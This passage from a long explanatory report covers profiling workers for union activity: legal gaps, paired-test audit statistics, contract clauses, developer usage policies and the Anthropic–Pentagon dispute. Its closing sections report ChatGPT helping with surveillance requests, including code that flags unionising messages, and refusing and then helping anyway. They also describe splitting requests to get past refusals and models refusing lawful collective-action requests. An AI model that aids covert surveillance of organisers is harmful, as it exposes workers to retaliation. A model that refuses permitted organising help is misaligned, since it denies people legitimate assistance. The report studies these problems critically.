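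The 2010 ban already covers anyone who compiles a list for employers or agencies, including third parties like Kerr, so the third addition matters mainly for other users. The law firm Lewis Silkin says the change extends the protection to bodies other than employers and employment agencies. One example might be a warehouse operator that takes all its staff from an agency and tells the agency whom not to send, a situation much like Smith's.

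So far, the Act only creates a power to make these additions through regulations. The UK government's *Factsheet* describes the Act as broadening the protections that "may be made in regulations", and Brightmine reports that ministers expect the measures to take effect in 2027. The law firm Osborne Clarke was still waiting for a consultation on the details in 2026.

The Act also protects strikers from penalties short of dismissal, such as losing shifts. According to Lewis Silkin, this protection applies only if the employer's sole or main purpose is to deter or punish industrial action, so a company that acts on the disruption score to keep its shifts staffed has a defence here too.

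British data-protection law fills some of the gap. Britain kept Article 9 after leaving the EU, but its courts don't have to follow EU rulings made since the end of 2020, including C-184/20 and SCHUFA. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also relaxed the British version of Article 22. Employers may now let software make most serious decisions alone, provided they tell the person and offer human review. They face stricter limits if the decision uses special data. The Leeds workers therefore have more reason than their EU colleagues to argue that a disruption score reveals who is in the union.

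Ministers will also have to decide whose names make a list unlawful. The 2010 wording covers people who have joined a union or taken part in its activities. If the new regulations keep that wording, they would not protect a job applicant who has done neither but is turned down because software predicts she will organise next year.

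## How can a profiling system be tested for harm to protected activity?

Many of the disputes described so far depend on whether a system gives people worse scores because they organise, strike or complain. An outsider can investigate this without understanding the model's formula. One method compares people who did and did not take part in a protected act, and another follows the same people's scores before and after it. A third, the paired test, feeds the system pairs of records that differ only in the traces the act leaves. The paired test gives the clearest evidence about the software, but the other two better show what happens to real workers.

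### Comparing real workers

Suppose 100 of a warehouse's 1,000 workers went on strike, and its risk system later flagged 25 of them and 75 of the other 900. A striker was three times as likely as a colleague to get a flag. Splitting the figures by shift could give a different picture:

| Shift | Strikers with a flag | Others with a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Night | 24 of 80 (30%) | 36 of 120 (30%) |
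| Day | 1 of 20 (5%) | 39 of 780 (5%) |
| Both | 25 of 100 (25%) | 75 of 900 (8%) |

The system flags strikers and other workers at the same rate within each shift. It flags night workers more often, and most of the strikers work nights.

An auditor has to compare people in similar jobs, but adjusting for too much can hide the harm. Deliveroo's ranking would have looked harmless if someone had compared strikers only with riders who had missed the same number of sessions, because strikes lowered riders' ranks by causing them to miss sessions. The auditor should generally adjust for facts settled before the protected act, such as shift or pay grade, but not for records that the act itself produces.

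Tracking the same people over time controls for many of the fixed differences between them. If strikers' average risk score rises from 40 to 52 in the month after a strike, while their colleagues' average on the same shifts rises from 41 to 45, about eight points of the strikers' increase need an explanation. The auditor should also check whether scores were already rising before the strike or complaint. People often complain after a quarrel with a manager, and the quarrel may have started raising their scores before they complained.

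This method can catch effects that nobody thought to look for, such as a retaliatory performance review that causes an insider-risk system to start scoring a whistleblower. But it needs old scores and a clear date, so it works better for a strike than for an organising campaign, which may build up over a year of conversations.

### The paired test

Researchers have long tested employers by sending them pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. An auditor can do something similar with a scoring system. She copies a worker's record, adds an absence on a strike day, a call to the complaint line and some extra messages to other teams to one copy, and runs both copies through the software. In an invented test of 400 pairs, the results are:

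| | Flag without the traces | No flag without the traces |
|---|---|---|
| **Flag with the traces** | 40 | 60 |
| **No flag with the traces** | 12 | 288 |

In 328 pairs the traces made no difference to the outcome. If they had no effect on average, the other 72 pairs should split about evenly, with 36 going each way. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

(60 − 12)² / (60 + 12) = 2,304 / 72 = 32

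Chance alone would produce a figure above 3.84, the usual 5 per cent threshold, about one time in twenty. It would produce a figure as high as 32 less than once in ten million tests. The size of the effect matters more in practice. The system flagged 100 of the 400 records (25 per cent) with the traces and 52 (13 per cent) without them, a difference of 12 percentage points with a margin of error of about four.

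Because the records in each pair differ only in the traces, this shows that the traces raise the flag rate for records like these. The result applies to the software version the auditor tested and the traces she chose. If the software always gives the same result for the same record, even one pair with different results shows that the traces mattered for that record. The statistics are then needed only to judge whether the pattern probably holds across the workforce. If the software's results vary from run to run, she should first test identical copies of records to see how often their results differ.

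A third copy of each record, with an absence of the same length on an ordinary day, would make the test more informative. If the system flags both absences equally often, it penalises strikers like anyone else who misses work, much as Deliveroo did. If it flags the strike-day absence more often, it is responding to something closer to the strike itself.

The main weakness is that the auditor invents the traces. If she adds messages to one worker's record but not to the recipients' records, the system may flag the inconsistency. Real organisers may also behave differently from the ones she imagines. Volunteers from a past campaign could give her their own records to use as a model.

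Even a perfect paired test cannot establish motive, because a model built to find organisers and one built to predict resignations could both produce the figures above. The test also cannot show that any manager acted on a flag. A court that followed the reasoning in the Deliveroo case would probably ask the company to justify the effect, but the US labour board's prosecutor would still have to prove that the employer knew about the protected activity and was hostile to it. The test result could help prove knowledge, at least for later decisions, because a company that has seen it can hardly deny knowing what its software does.

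That gives companies a reason not to test, but California's employment-discrimination rules encourage testing. According to Inside Privacy's *Navigating California's New and Emerging AI Employment Regulations*, an employer can cite anti-bias testing in its defence, and a worker can use the lack of testing as evidence against the employer. But these rules concern protected characteristics such as race and sex, so they give employers no similar incentive to test how their systems treat strikers.

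### Testing without giving the employer a list

Comparing real workers requires someone to know who joined the union, went on strike or complained. Employers often record sex and age anyway, but a list of union supporters is exactly what a hostile employer would want. The EU's AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect bias under strict conditions, but that permission doesn't make such a list any safer. There are several ways to avoid giving one to the employer:

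| Method | Who can see who took part | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic records | Nobody, as the people are invented | The traces may be unrealistic |
| Trusted third party | The auditor | Both sides have to trust the auditor |
| Data held by workers | The workers or their union | The people who contribute may be unusual |
| Group totals | Nobody, if the groups are large | Totals can't show which individuals the system flagged |

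Synthetic records are the best place to start because an auditor can run the paired test on them without naming anyone. They are also the most practical way to test how a system treats future whistleblowers, since nobody has a reliable list of people who are still gathering evidence.

If the paired test finds an effect, a third party can check whether it also affects real workers. The union might give an auditor 100 staff numbers, and the company might supply scores for all 1,000 workers. The auditor would return only the totals for each group, so neither side would see the other's file, but a court order or a security breach could expose the combined file while it exists. The union's list would also leave out supporters who haven't joined. If the system flags them too, they will raise the flag rate in the comparison group and make the gap look smaller than it is.

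Workers could instead collect the data themselves. The Roosevelt Institute's *Significant Decisions* proposes that unions pool the answers workers receive under California's rules on automated decisions, which businesses must comply with by January 2027. In its example, 10,000 workers ask how a system evaluated them. This could work well at a large employer. However, if a system has made more than four decisions about a worker within 12 months, the employer may describe how it treated similar workers on average instead of explaining her own result, which would hide the difference the union is looking for.

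The employer also learns who sent a request. If mostly union members ask, their requests become a rough membership list. A union should therefore recruit plenty of non-members, whom it needs for the comparison anyway.

Group totals reveal less about individuals than personal records do, but they are weaker evidence. If the departments with the most strikers also have the highest flag rates, the system may be flagging strikers, or it may be flagging everyone in departments with bad working conditions. Totals can also identify people in small groups. If all six people in a department went on strike, the department's total shows that each of them did.

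### Which fixes survive a test?

Deleting a feature often leaves its proxies in place, and the paired test can measure how much of the effect remains. Suppose the company removes message counts, retrains its model and runs the same 400 pairs again. If the number of records flagged only when the traces are present falls from 60 to 50, most of the effect remains.

Excusing protected absences works better when the protected act happens on a specific date. If a company leaves strike days out of both the score and the training data, a paired test should show that an absence on one of those days does not affect the score. Messages and calls from before the strike may still raise it.

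Limiting how employers may use data protects organisers without anyone having to identify them. IAM's *Protecting Worker Privacy*, contract language from the machinists' union, restricts the use of surveillance data to safety and security. It bans using the data for discipline, productivity monitoring or evaluation, and bans surveillance equipment in break rooms. An employer could still describe an insider-risk system as a security measure, but the clause would prevent it from using the data to discipline anyone.

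Short retention periods also help. AFSCME's *July 2026 Lunch and Learn Electronic Monitoring and Surveillance in the Workplace* (2026), guidance from a public employees' union, recommends writing them into contracts. If a warehouse deletes location records after 30 days, a manager can't search six months of an organiser's movements for minor breaches. But deletion can destroy the evidence needed for comparisons over time. California's discrimination rules require employers to keep records such as selection criteria and relevant outputs for four years. A reasonable compromise would be to delete raw messages and movements quickly, while an outside body keeps the scores and the summary figures behind them.

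### How often do human reviewers overrule a score?

The best evidence comes from public services, because employers rarely publish their figures. From 2014 to 2019, Poland used an automated system to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than 1% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group.

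*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault caused the county's software to show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong. They could check the score against other information about the families, which a supervisor who sees only a list of employees sorted by score cannot do.

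Reviewers can overrule many flags without removing the bias. In the paired test, the system flagged 100 records with traces of protected activity and 52 without. If reviewers overrule one flag in a hundred, the gap barely changes. If they overrule half at random, 50 and 26 remain, and the records with the traces are still nearly twice as likely to stay flagged. To close the gap, reviewers would have to recognise which flags resulted from protected activity. An auditor can check whether they do by putting both versions of each record through the whole process, including the review, without telling the reviewers which records are tests.

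Under a California law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on one primarily, a human has to corroborate the decision with relevant supporting information, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). This is a better check than a signature on a list, but its value depends largely on what counts as corroboration. A manager could confirm from the scanner log that an organiser had 34 idle minutes a shift without asking what she was doing in that time.

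Workers would be able to ask for the data behind such a decision, according to the California State Senate's *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours*. This could help a union collect evidence. An earlier version of the measure also barred uses that might interfere with labour protections, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature, but neither Xinhua nor the State Senate page mentions this ban when describing the final measure. Newsom had vetoed a 2025 bill that would have forbidden employers to use such systems to discipline workers for unionising. He called its rules overly broad, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025).

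### What unions have won in their contracts

Regulators and courts can sometimes order a company to open its system, as they did with Foodinho in Italy. In the United States, a union contract may offer a more direct route. *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026), published by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, reports a survey of 1,634 union members conducted in January and February 2025. Of these members, 38 per cent knew of at least one contract provision on automated management or surveillance, and another 42 per cent didn't know whether they had one. The most common provision, reported by 23 per cent, was notice of new monitoring tools. A right to an explanation of how the employer would use the data was reported by 18 per cent, and a right to correct the data by 12 per cent.

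The six provisions in the questionnaire did not include a right to test the system. Access to data and the right to dispute a decision come closest, but both mostly help a worker with her own case.

The survey measures what members believe about their contracts, which may differ from what the contracts contain. Surprisingly, 51 per cent of members whose contracts dated from 2021 or earlier reported a provision, compared with 36 per cent of those with contracts from 2024 or 2025. Some members may have been thinking of older clauses about technology in general. Members who reported a provision were more likely to say that they understood the tools and had a say in how their employer used technology, though Hertel-Fernandez doesn't claim that the provisions caused this.

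Kresge's *Negotiating Tech* (2025) is an inventory that draws on more than 500 contracts and includes technology provisions from over 175 of them. That share, about a third, isn't an estimate for all US contracts, and many of the provisions concern matters other than monitoring. According to Malone's *Automation meets arbitration*, some agreements require human oversight of disciplinary decisions, and some protect employees from blame for an automated system's mistakes.

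A warehouse union could ask for the right to have its own expert test a risk score, including by running paired records through it.

Few workers could use such a right, because only about one in ten US workers belongs to a union. If 38 per cent of those members are covered by a provision on monitoring, they make up roughly 4 per cent of the workforce. Employers may resist even established unions, because federal law doesn't clearly require them to bargain over algorithmic management as a whole, according to the Roosevelt Institute.

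### Do official assessments look for this harm?

California came close to requiring businesses to consider it. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Risk Assessment Regulations* (2023), a draft for discussion by its board, said businesses had to consider whether their use of personal data might deter free speech and association, harm people's ability to take collective action, or impede the right to unionise. The agency then weakened the rules in stages:

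| Version | Harm to organising | Deterring speech | Testing the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion draft, December 2023 | Businesses must consider it | Businesses must consider it | They must explain how they check accuracy, reliability and fairness |
| Formal proposal, November 2024 | Not listed | An optional example about disclosing what people read or watch | They must say whether they checked that it works and doesn't discriminate against protected classes |
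| Final rules, September 2025 | Not listed | Not listed | An optional safeguard |

In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the agency said it had dropped the duty to report on testing to simplify implementation for businesses. It also removed the remaining example about speech as redundant, reasoning that disclosing someone's reading habits without properly informing them already impairs their control over their data. That explanation covers the privacy problem but not the chilling effect, because a worker can know exactly what her employer collects and still be afraid to read about unions.

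The agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) would have forbidden a business to go ahead with processing when the risks outweighed the benefits. The final version instead describes restricting or prohibiting such processing as the goal of an assessment. Businesses still have to identify negative effects on privacy, but they no longer have to document them in the assessment report. The Roosevelt Institute adds that businesses don't need to consult the workers they assess, or submit the full report unless the agency asks for it. In a June 2025 letter published by the privacy group EPIC (2025), critics called the rules a "profound lost opportunity, especially for workers".

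The Colorado Department of Law's *Code of Colorado Regulations* lists "speech harms or associational harms" among the risks that a data protection assessment may, but need not, consider. Colorado's general privacy law also doesn't protect people as employees.

New York City requires independent bias audits of some hiring and promotion software. These audits compare results by sex, race and ethnicity, so a system could pass while rejecting every applicant whose record suggests union activity. Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a 2024 study and found published audits from only 18.

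## What changes when general-purpose AI models do the monitoring?

A risk score measures the same things until someone rebuilds it, but a manager using a general-purpose AI model can change what it looks for by typing a new instruction. The large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can follow such instructions on documents they have never processed, so they can search staff messages for an attitude or a plan as well as for specific words.

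Amazon's planned keyword filter would have missed a message like "Nights, stay ten minutes on Thursday and bring your payslips. Not a word to Martin." A language model would probably identify this as organising. It could do the same in Spanish or slang, and it would be less likely than the filter to flag a message about a credit union.

Language models also make data fusion easier. Joining a chat log to shift records and complaints used to require someone to match up the columns. A manager can now give a model all three files and ask for a paragraph about each employee. The paragraph may contain mistakes, but it will probably be more persuasive than a numerical score.

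If an instruction is as vague as "find the troublemakers", the model has to supply its own definition, which might include bullies, thieves and people who complain about broken equipment. Two managers could get different lists from the same messages, and so could one manager who asked twice. A paired test would still work, but each test would cover only one combination of model and instruction, so an auditor would need the employer to save every instruction it used.

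Saved instructions and summaries could also help a dismissed organiser in the United States prove that her employer knew about her union activity and was hostile to it. An instruction to find troublemakers is some evidence of hostility, and a summary describing her as the night shift's main union contact is good evidence of knowledge.

### What models can infer from text

In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested how well language models could infer facts such as location, income and sex from the comments of 520 Reddit users. The researchers didn't know the true answers, so they compared the models' guesses with those of people who had studied the same profiles. The best model, GPT-4, matched the human answer on its first guess about 85 per cent of the time.

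More recent work tests agents, models that can search for information and take several steps on their own. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) revisits a well-known privacy failure: Netflix published film ratings without customers' names, and researchers still identified some of the customers. When given the least information about each person, agents identified 79.2 per cent of people, compared with 56.0 per cent for an older matching method. In other tests, agents sometimes linked records to a person when nobody had asked them to. An employer that asks an agent to summarise an "anonymous" staff survey could therefore learn who wrote which comment.

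Rewording a message doesn't reliably hide its author's traits, because a model can infer them from the clues that remain. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines rewording with a technique that makes models refuse to answer. This reduced open-source models' accuracy at inferring traits from around 50 per cent to below 5 per cent. The result is promising for public posts, but workers can't easily run every message through such a tool before sending it on the company's chat system.

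None of these experiments measured how well a model can identify union supporters. Ordinary writing contains many clues to a person's age and location, but an organiser may take care not to reveal their union support. An employer would, however, have more evidence than a few public comments, including replies from less careful colleagues.

### What it costs to read everything

Suppose 10,000 employees each send 100 messages a day, and each message is 50 tokens long. A token is a word or part of a word, and AI developers charge by the token. Together, the employees send a million messages a day, or 50 million tokens.

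Anthropic launched Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, in October 2025 at a price of $1 per million tokens of input and $5 per million tokens of output. At that price, processing the messages would cost $50 a day. If the employer sent each person's messages together, with 500 tokens of instructions, and got back a 100-token summary, the total would be about $60:

| | Language model | Human readers |
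|---|---|---|
| Amount to read each day | 55 million tokens, including instructions | About 37.5 million words |
| Working time | Depends on how many requests run at once | 2,500 hours, or about 313 full-time readers |
| Cost per day | $60 | $50,000 |
| Cost per employee over 250 working days | $1.50 | $1,250 |

The human figures are based on four tokens for every three words, a reading speed of 250 words a minute and pay of $20 an hour. A model that cost ten times as much would still cost less than an eightieth as much as the readers. Staab and colleagues found a similar gap in their experiment, where the models cost about a hundredth as much as people.

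Checking the results costs more than running the model. If the model wrongly flags one message in a thousand, it will produce about 1,000 false alarms a day. Spending three minutes on each would take 50 hours and cost $1,000, more than 16 times what the model costs. An employer therefore has a financial reason to skip the checks, and the employees whom the model has misunderstood will bear the consequences.

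### Uses at work and in government

Employers were already analysing staff chat with more specialised AI. In February 2024 CNBC reported that Walmart, Delta, Starbucks and other large companies used software from Aware, an Ohio company, to monitor messages on services such as Slack and Microsoft Teams. The software tracked employees' mood and looked for behaviour such as bullying and harassment. Aware said its analytics tool could not name individual employees, but a separate tool for investigations could do so in circumstances the client had defined in advance.

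That safeguard depends on what the client chooses to define as a risk. It is also a feature of one product, so an employer that sends exported messages to a general-purpose model has to build its own restrictions. There is still little public evidence that employers use such models to look for organisers, although this may partly be because outsiders cannot see the instructions a company gives the model.

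There is better evidence of attempts to monitor protest. In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts that it linked to China and that had used ChatGPT to debug code for a social media monitoring tool. Hussain (2026) reports in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* that the tool was meant to find human-rights demonstrations and pass information to the Chinese authorities. In this case ChatGPT was helping to build the tool rather than reading the posts itself. In the United States, the claim that officials use AI to review visa holders' posts still rests mainly on press reports.

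### What developers forbid

Three leading developers restrict surveillance in their terms of use. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' change-tracking page, *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect eight days later. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is much shorter than the other two.

| Developer | What the policy forbids | What it leaves open |
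|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tracking people's communications or associations without consent; scoring their trustworthiness or social behaviour without notice or consent | Evaluating workers, if a qualified person reviews the result and the worker knows that AI was involved; different terms for some governments |
| OpenAI | Profiling people's private information without authorisation; inferring sensitive attributes; inferring emotions at work | Police and intelligence uses that OpenAI approves, and other exceptions for particular partners |
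| Google | Tracking or monitoring people without consent | Exceptions where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm |

These rules would forbid much of the profiling described in earlier sections. OpenAI's ban on inferring emotions at work isn't limited to faces and voices, so it appears to cover chat messages, unlike the ban in the EU's AI Act. Anthropic's rule on associations seems to cover a secret list of organisers.

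But a lot depends on consent. An employee who accepts a monitoring notice on her first day may count as having consented, even if she would have lost the job by refusing. The policies also contain little about labour rights. Anthropic's mentions trade union membership only in a rule about biometric data, and none of the three mentions strikes or whistleblowers.

OpenAI is more explicit about dissent in its principles for national security partnerships. It says it will not support domestic government use of its technology to retaliate against people for lawfully exercising their rights, or to infer sensitive traits about identifiable people and use those traits against them. The principles cover governments but not private employers.

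Anthropic also trains its general-access models on a constitution, a document about how they should behave. The version published in January 2026 includes freedom from undue surveillance among the values that Claude should weigh. It also argues that people who seize power illegitimately have always needed soldiers, officials and employees to cooperate. AI could replace those people, who would then have no chance to refuse, so Anthropic wants Claude to refuse as well. This reasoning applies to a government that wants to round up its critics, but it gives less guidance about a supermarket manager who asks which employees seem unhappy, because that request is far less extreme and may be innocent.

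### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US defence department. They later disagreed about how the military could use Claude. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. Police agencies had already complained about Anthropic's limits on surveillance, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America*.

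The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 27 February 2026, the date in ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026). According to Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026), the Pentagon told the military and defence contractors to stop using the company's products within six months.

The government mainly argues that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. That is a reasonable basis for declining to buy Claude. Anthropic objects to the further penalty, which it says would let officials punish any company that refuses their demands.

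"All lawful purposes" may also allow more surveillance than it seems to. Legal experts told Nolan that US authorities can buy personal data from brokers and have AI combine it, which can amount in practice to mass surveillance of Americans. A promise to obey the law adds no protection where the law has a gap. After *Laird v. Tatum* and *Clapper*, people who only suspect they are in such a system would also struggle to challenge it.

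The courts have reached different results because the Pentagon relied on two separate legal powers. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down one designation and permanently blocked the measures based on it. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that Lin called the designation "unlawful retaliation". She left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

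On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had enough grounds to treat continued use of Claude in its systems as a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed several rulings that favoured the government.

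Without waiting for the outcome, the Pentagon was preparing by September to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

### Do models refuse to help?

A model may refuse a request even if the customer ignores the usage policy. Hussain tested this between March and May 2026 by sending 110 surveillance requests to the free public version of ChatGPT. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plainly worded requests and 40 of the 55 that disguised or reframed their purpose.

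Several of the answers would have been useful to an employer that wanted to suppress dissent. When asked plainly for a product that secretly profiles employees' psychology, ChatGPT wrote a specification that included predictions of how likely each person was to resign or make a formal complaint. A disguised request produced a working program that flagged messages about unionising and alerted management. Sometimes ChatGPT refused and then helped anyway. For example, it declined to give instructions for identifying and suppressing dissidents, but then described how an AI surveillance system would identify protest organisers.

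The 60 per cent figure for plain requests isn't an estimate of how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. Hussain developed the requests partly by trial and error, ran each one only once in its original form, and was the only human judge of the answers, though two AI models that judged them independently mostly agreed with her. Many of the requests asked for technology with legitimate uses, and much of the information was probably already available online. The study does show that ChatGPT didn't refuse reliably, even when the requester made no effort to hide the purpose.

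Refusals can also suppress dissent. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models and found that Chinese-developed ones were much more likely to refuse a political request about China than the same request set abroad or in a fictional country. These models were more sensitive to whether a request would help people act together than to whether it criticised the government, even for peaceful pro-government rallies. Someone planning a march may therefore get less help than someone criticising the government.

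Neither study gave a model real staff messages and asked it to name the organisers. That would be the most useful test for workers, and researchers could run it with invented messages and the paired method. They could also vary the wording to see whether a model that refuses to list "union supporters" will list "people who may disrupt operations".

### Why refusals are easy to avoid

An employer can split the request into smaller ones. It could ask a model to summarise each person's messages, list who talks to whom, identify common complaints, and then sort the results. A personnel department might have a good reason for each step, and no step needs to mention a union. The purpose becomes clear only when someone combines the answers, and the employer can do that in a spreadsheet.

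Hussain's results suggest that models are poor at detecting this kind of risk. ChatGPT helped with 11 of the 12 requests that combined several surveillance methods, the highest rate of any category. Those requests described the whole combination, so a model would be even less likely to detect the purpose if the steps arrived in separate conversations.

A developer can look for patterns across an account's activity, as OpenAI presumably did before it banned the accounts linked to China. But that works only if the customer uses the developer's service. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where the developer can't see how it is used. Liu and colleagues point out that a downloaded copy keeps the limits trained into the model but not those built into the developer's service. Even the trained limits are weak, because anyone with a copy can retrain the model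 until it stops refusing. Liu and colleagues also found that the models that refused most often were not the hardest to get around.

Refusals may still stop a curious supervisor who has no technical help, and they make an employee decide whether to look for a way around them. They are much less of an obstacle to a government agency or a software vendor with its own engineers.

### Should companies set the limits?

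Relying on developers is risky because they can change their minds. Google said in 2018 that it would not build technology for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, but removed that promise in February 2025 (Fortune, 2025). In 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for "any lawful purpose". The agreement says the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, but experts told Nolan that this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon. According to Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, Google also has to remove technical safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful.

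Competition makes it harder for a company to keep limits on how its models are used, because it may lose the work to a competitor and the surveillance can go ahead anyway. OpenAI and xAI accepted terms similar to those Anthropic had refused, although Bullock thought OpenAI's contract gave some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance.

Employees used to provide another check. In 2018, protests by Google's staff helped end the company's work on Project Maven, a military programme for analysing drone footage. By May 2026, about a thousand people had signed a letter against the new agreement, but they had not succeeded. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organise.

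OpenAI's principles say that accountable democratic institutions, not a small group of private actors, should decide how governments use AI. This argument is persuasive when lawmakers have made a decision. If Congress has never voted on whether agencies may feed purchased data to AI, a company that refuses to help is not overriding the voters. But its refusal is a poor substitute for a law, since the company could decide to help next year.

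For workers, the main problem is that a usage policy is an agreement between the developer and its customer. A warehouse worker whose employer breaks the policy has no claim under it and will probably never find out about the breach. The usual penalty is the loss of the employer's account. By contrast, the EU's ban on predicting strikes by platform workers applies to any model the platform uses, including one it has downloaded and retrained. The people it protects can go to a regulator or a court.
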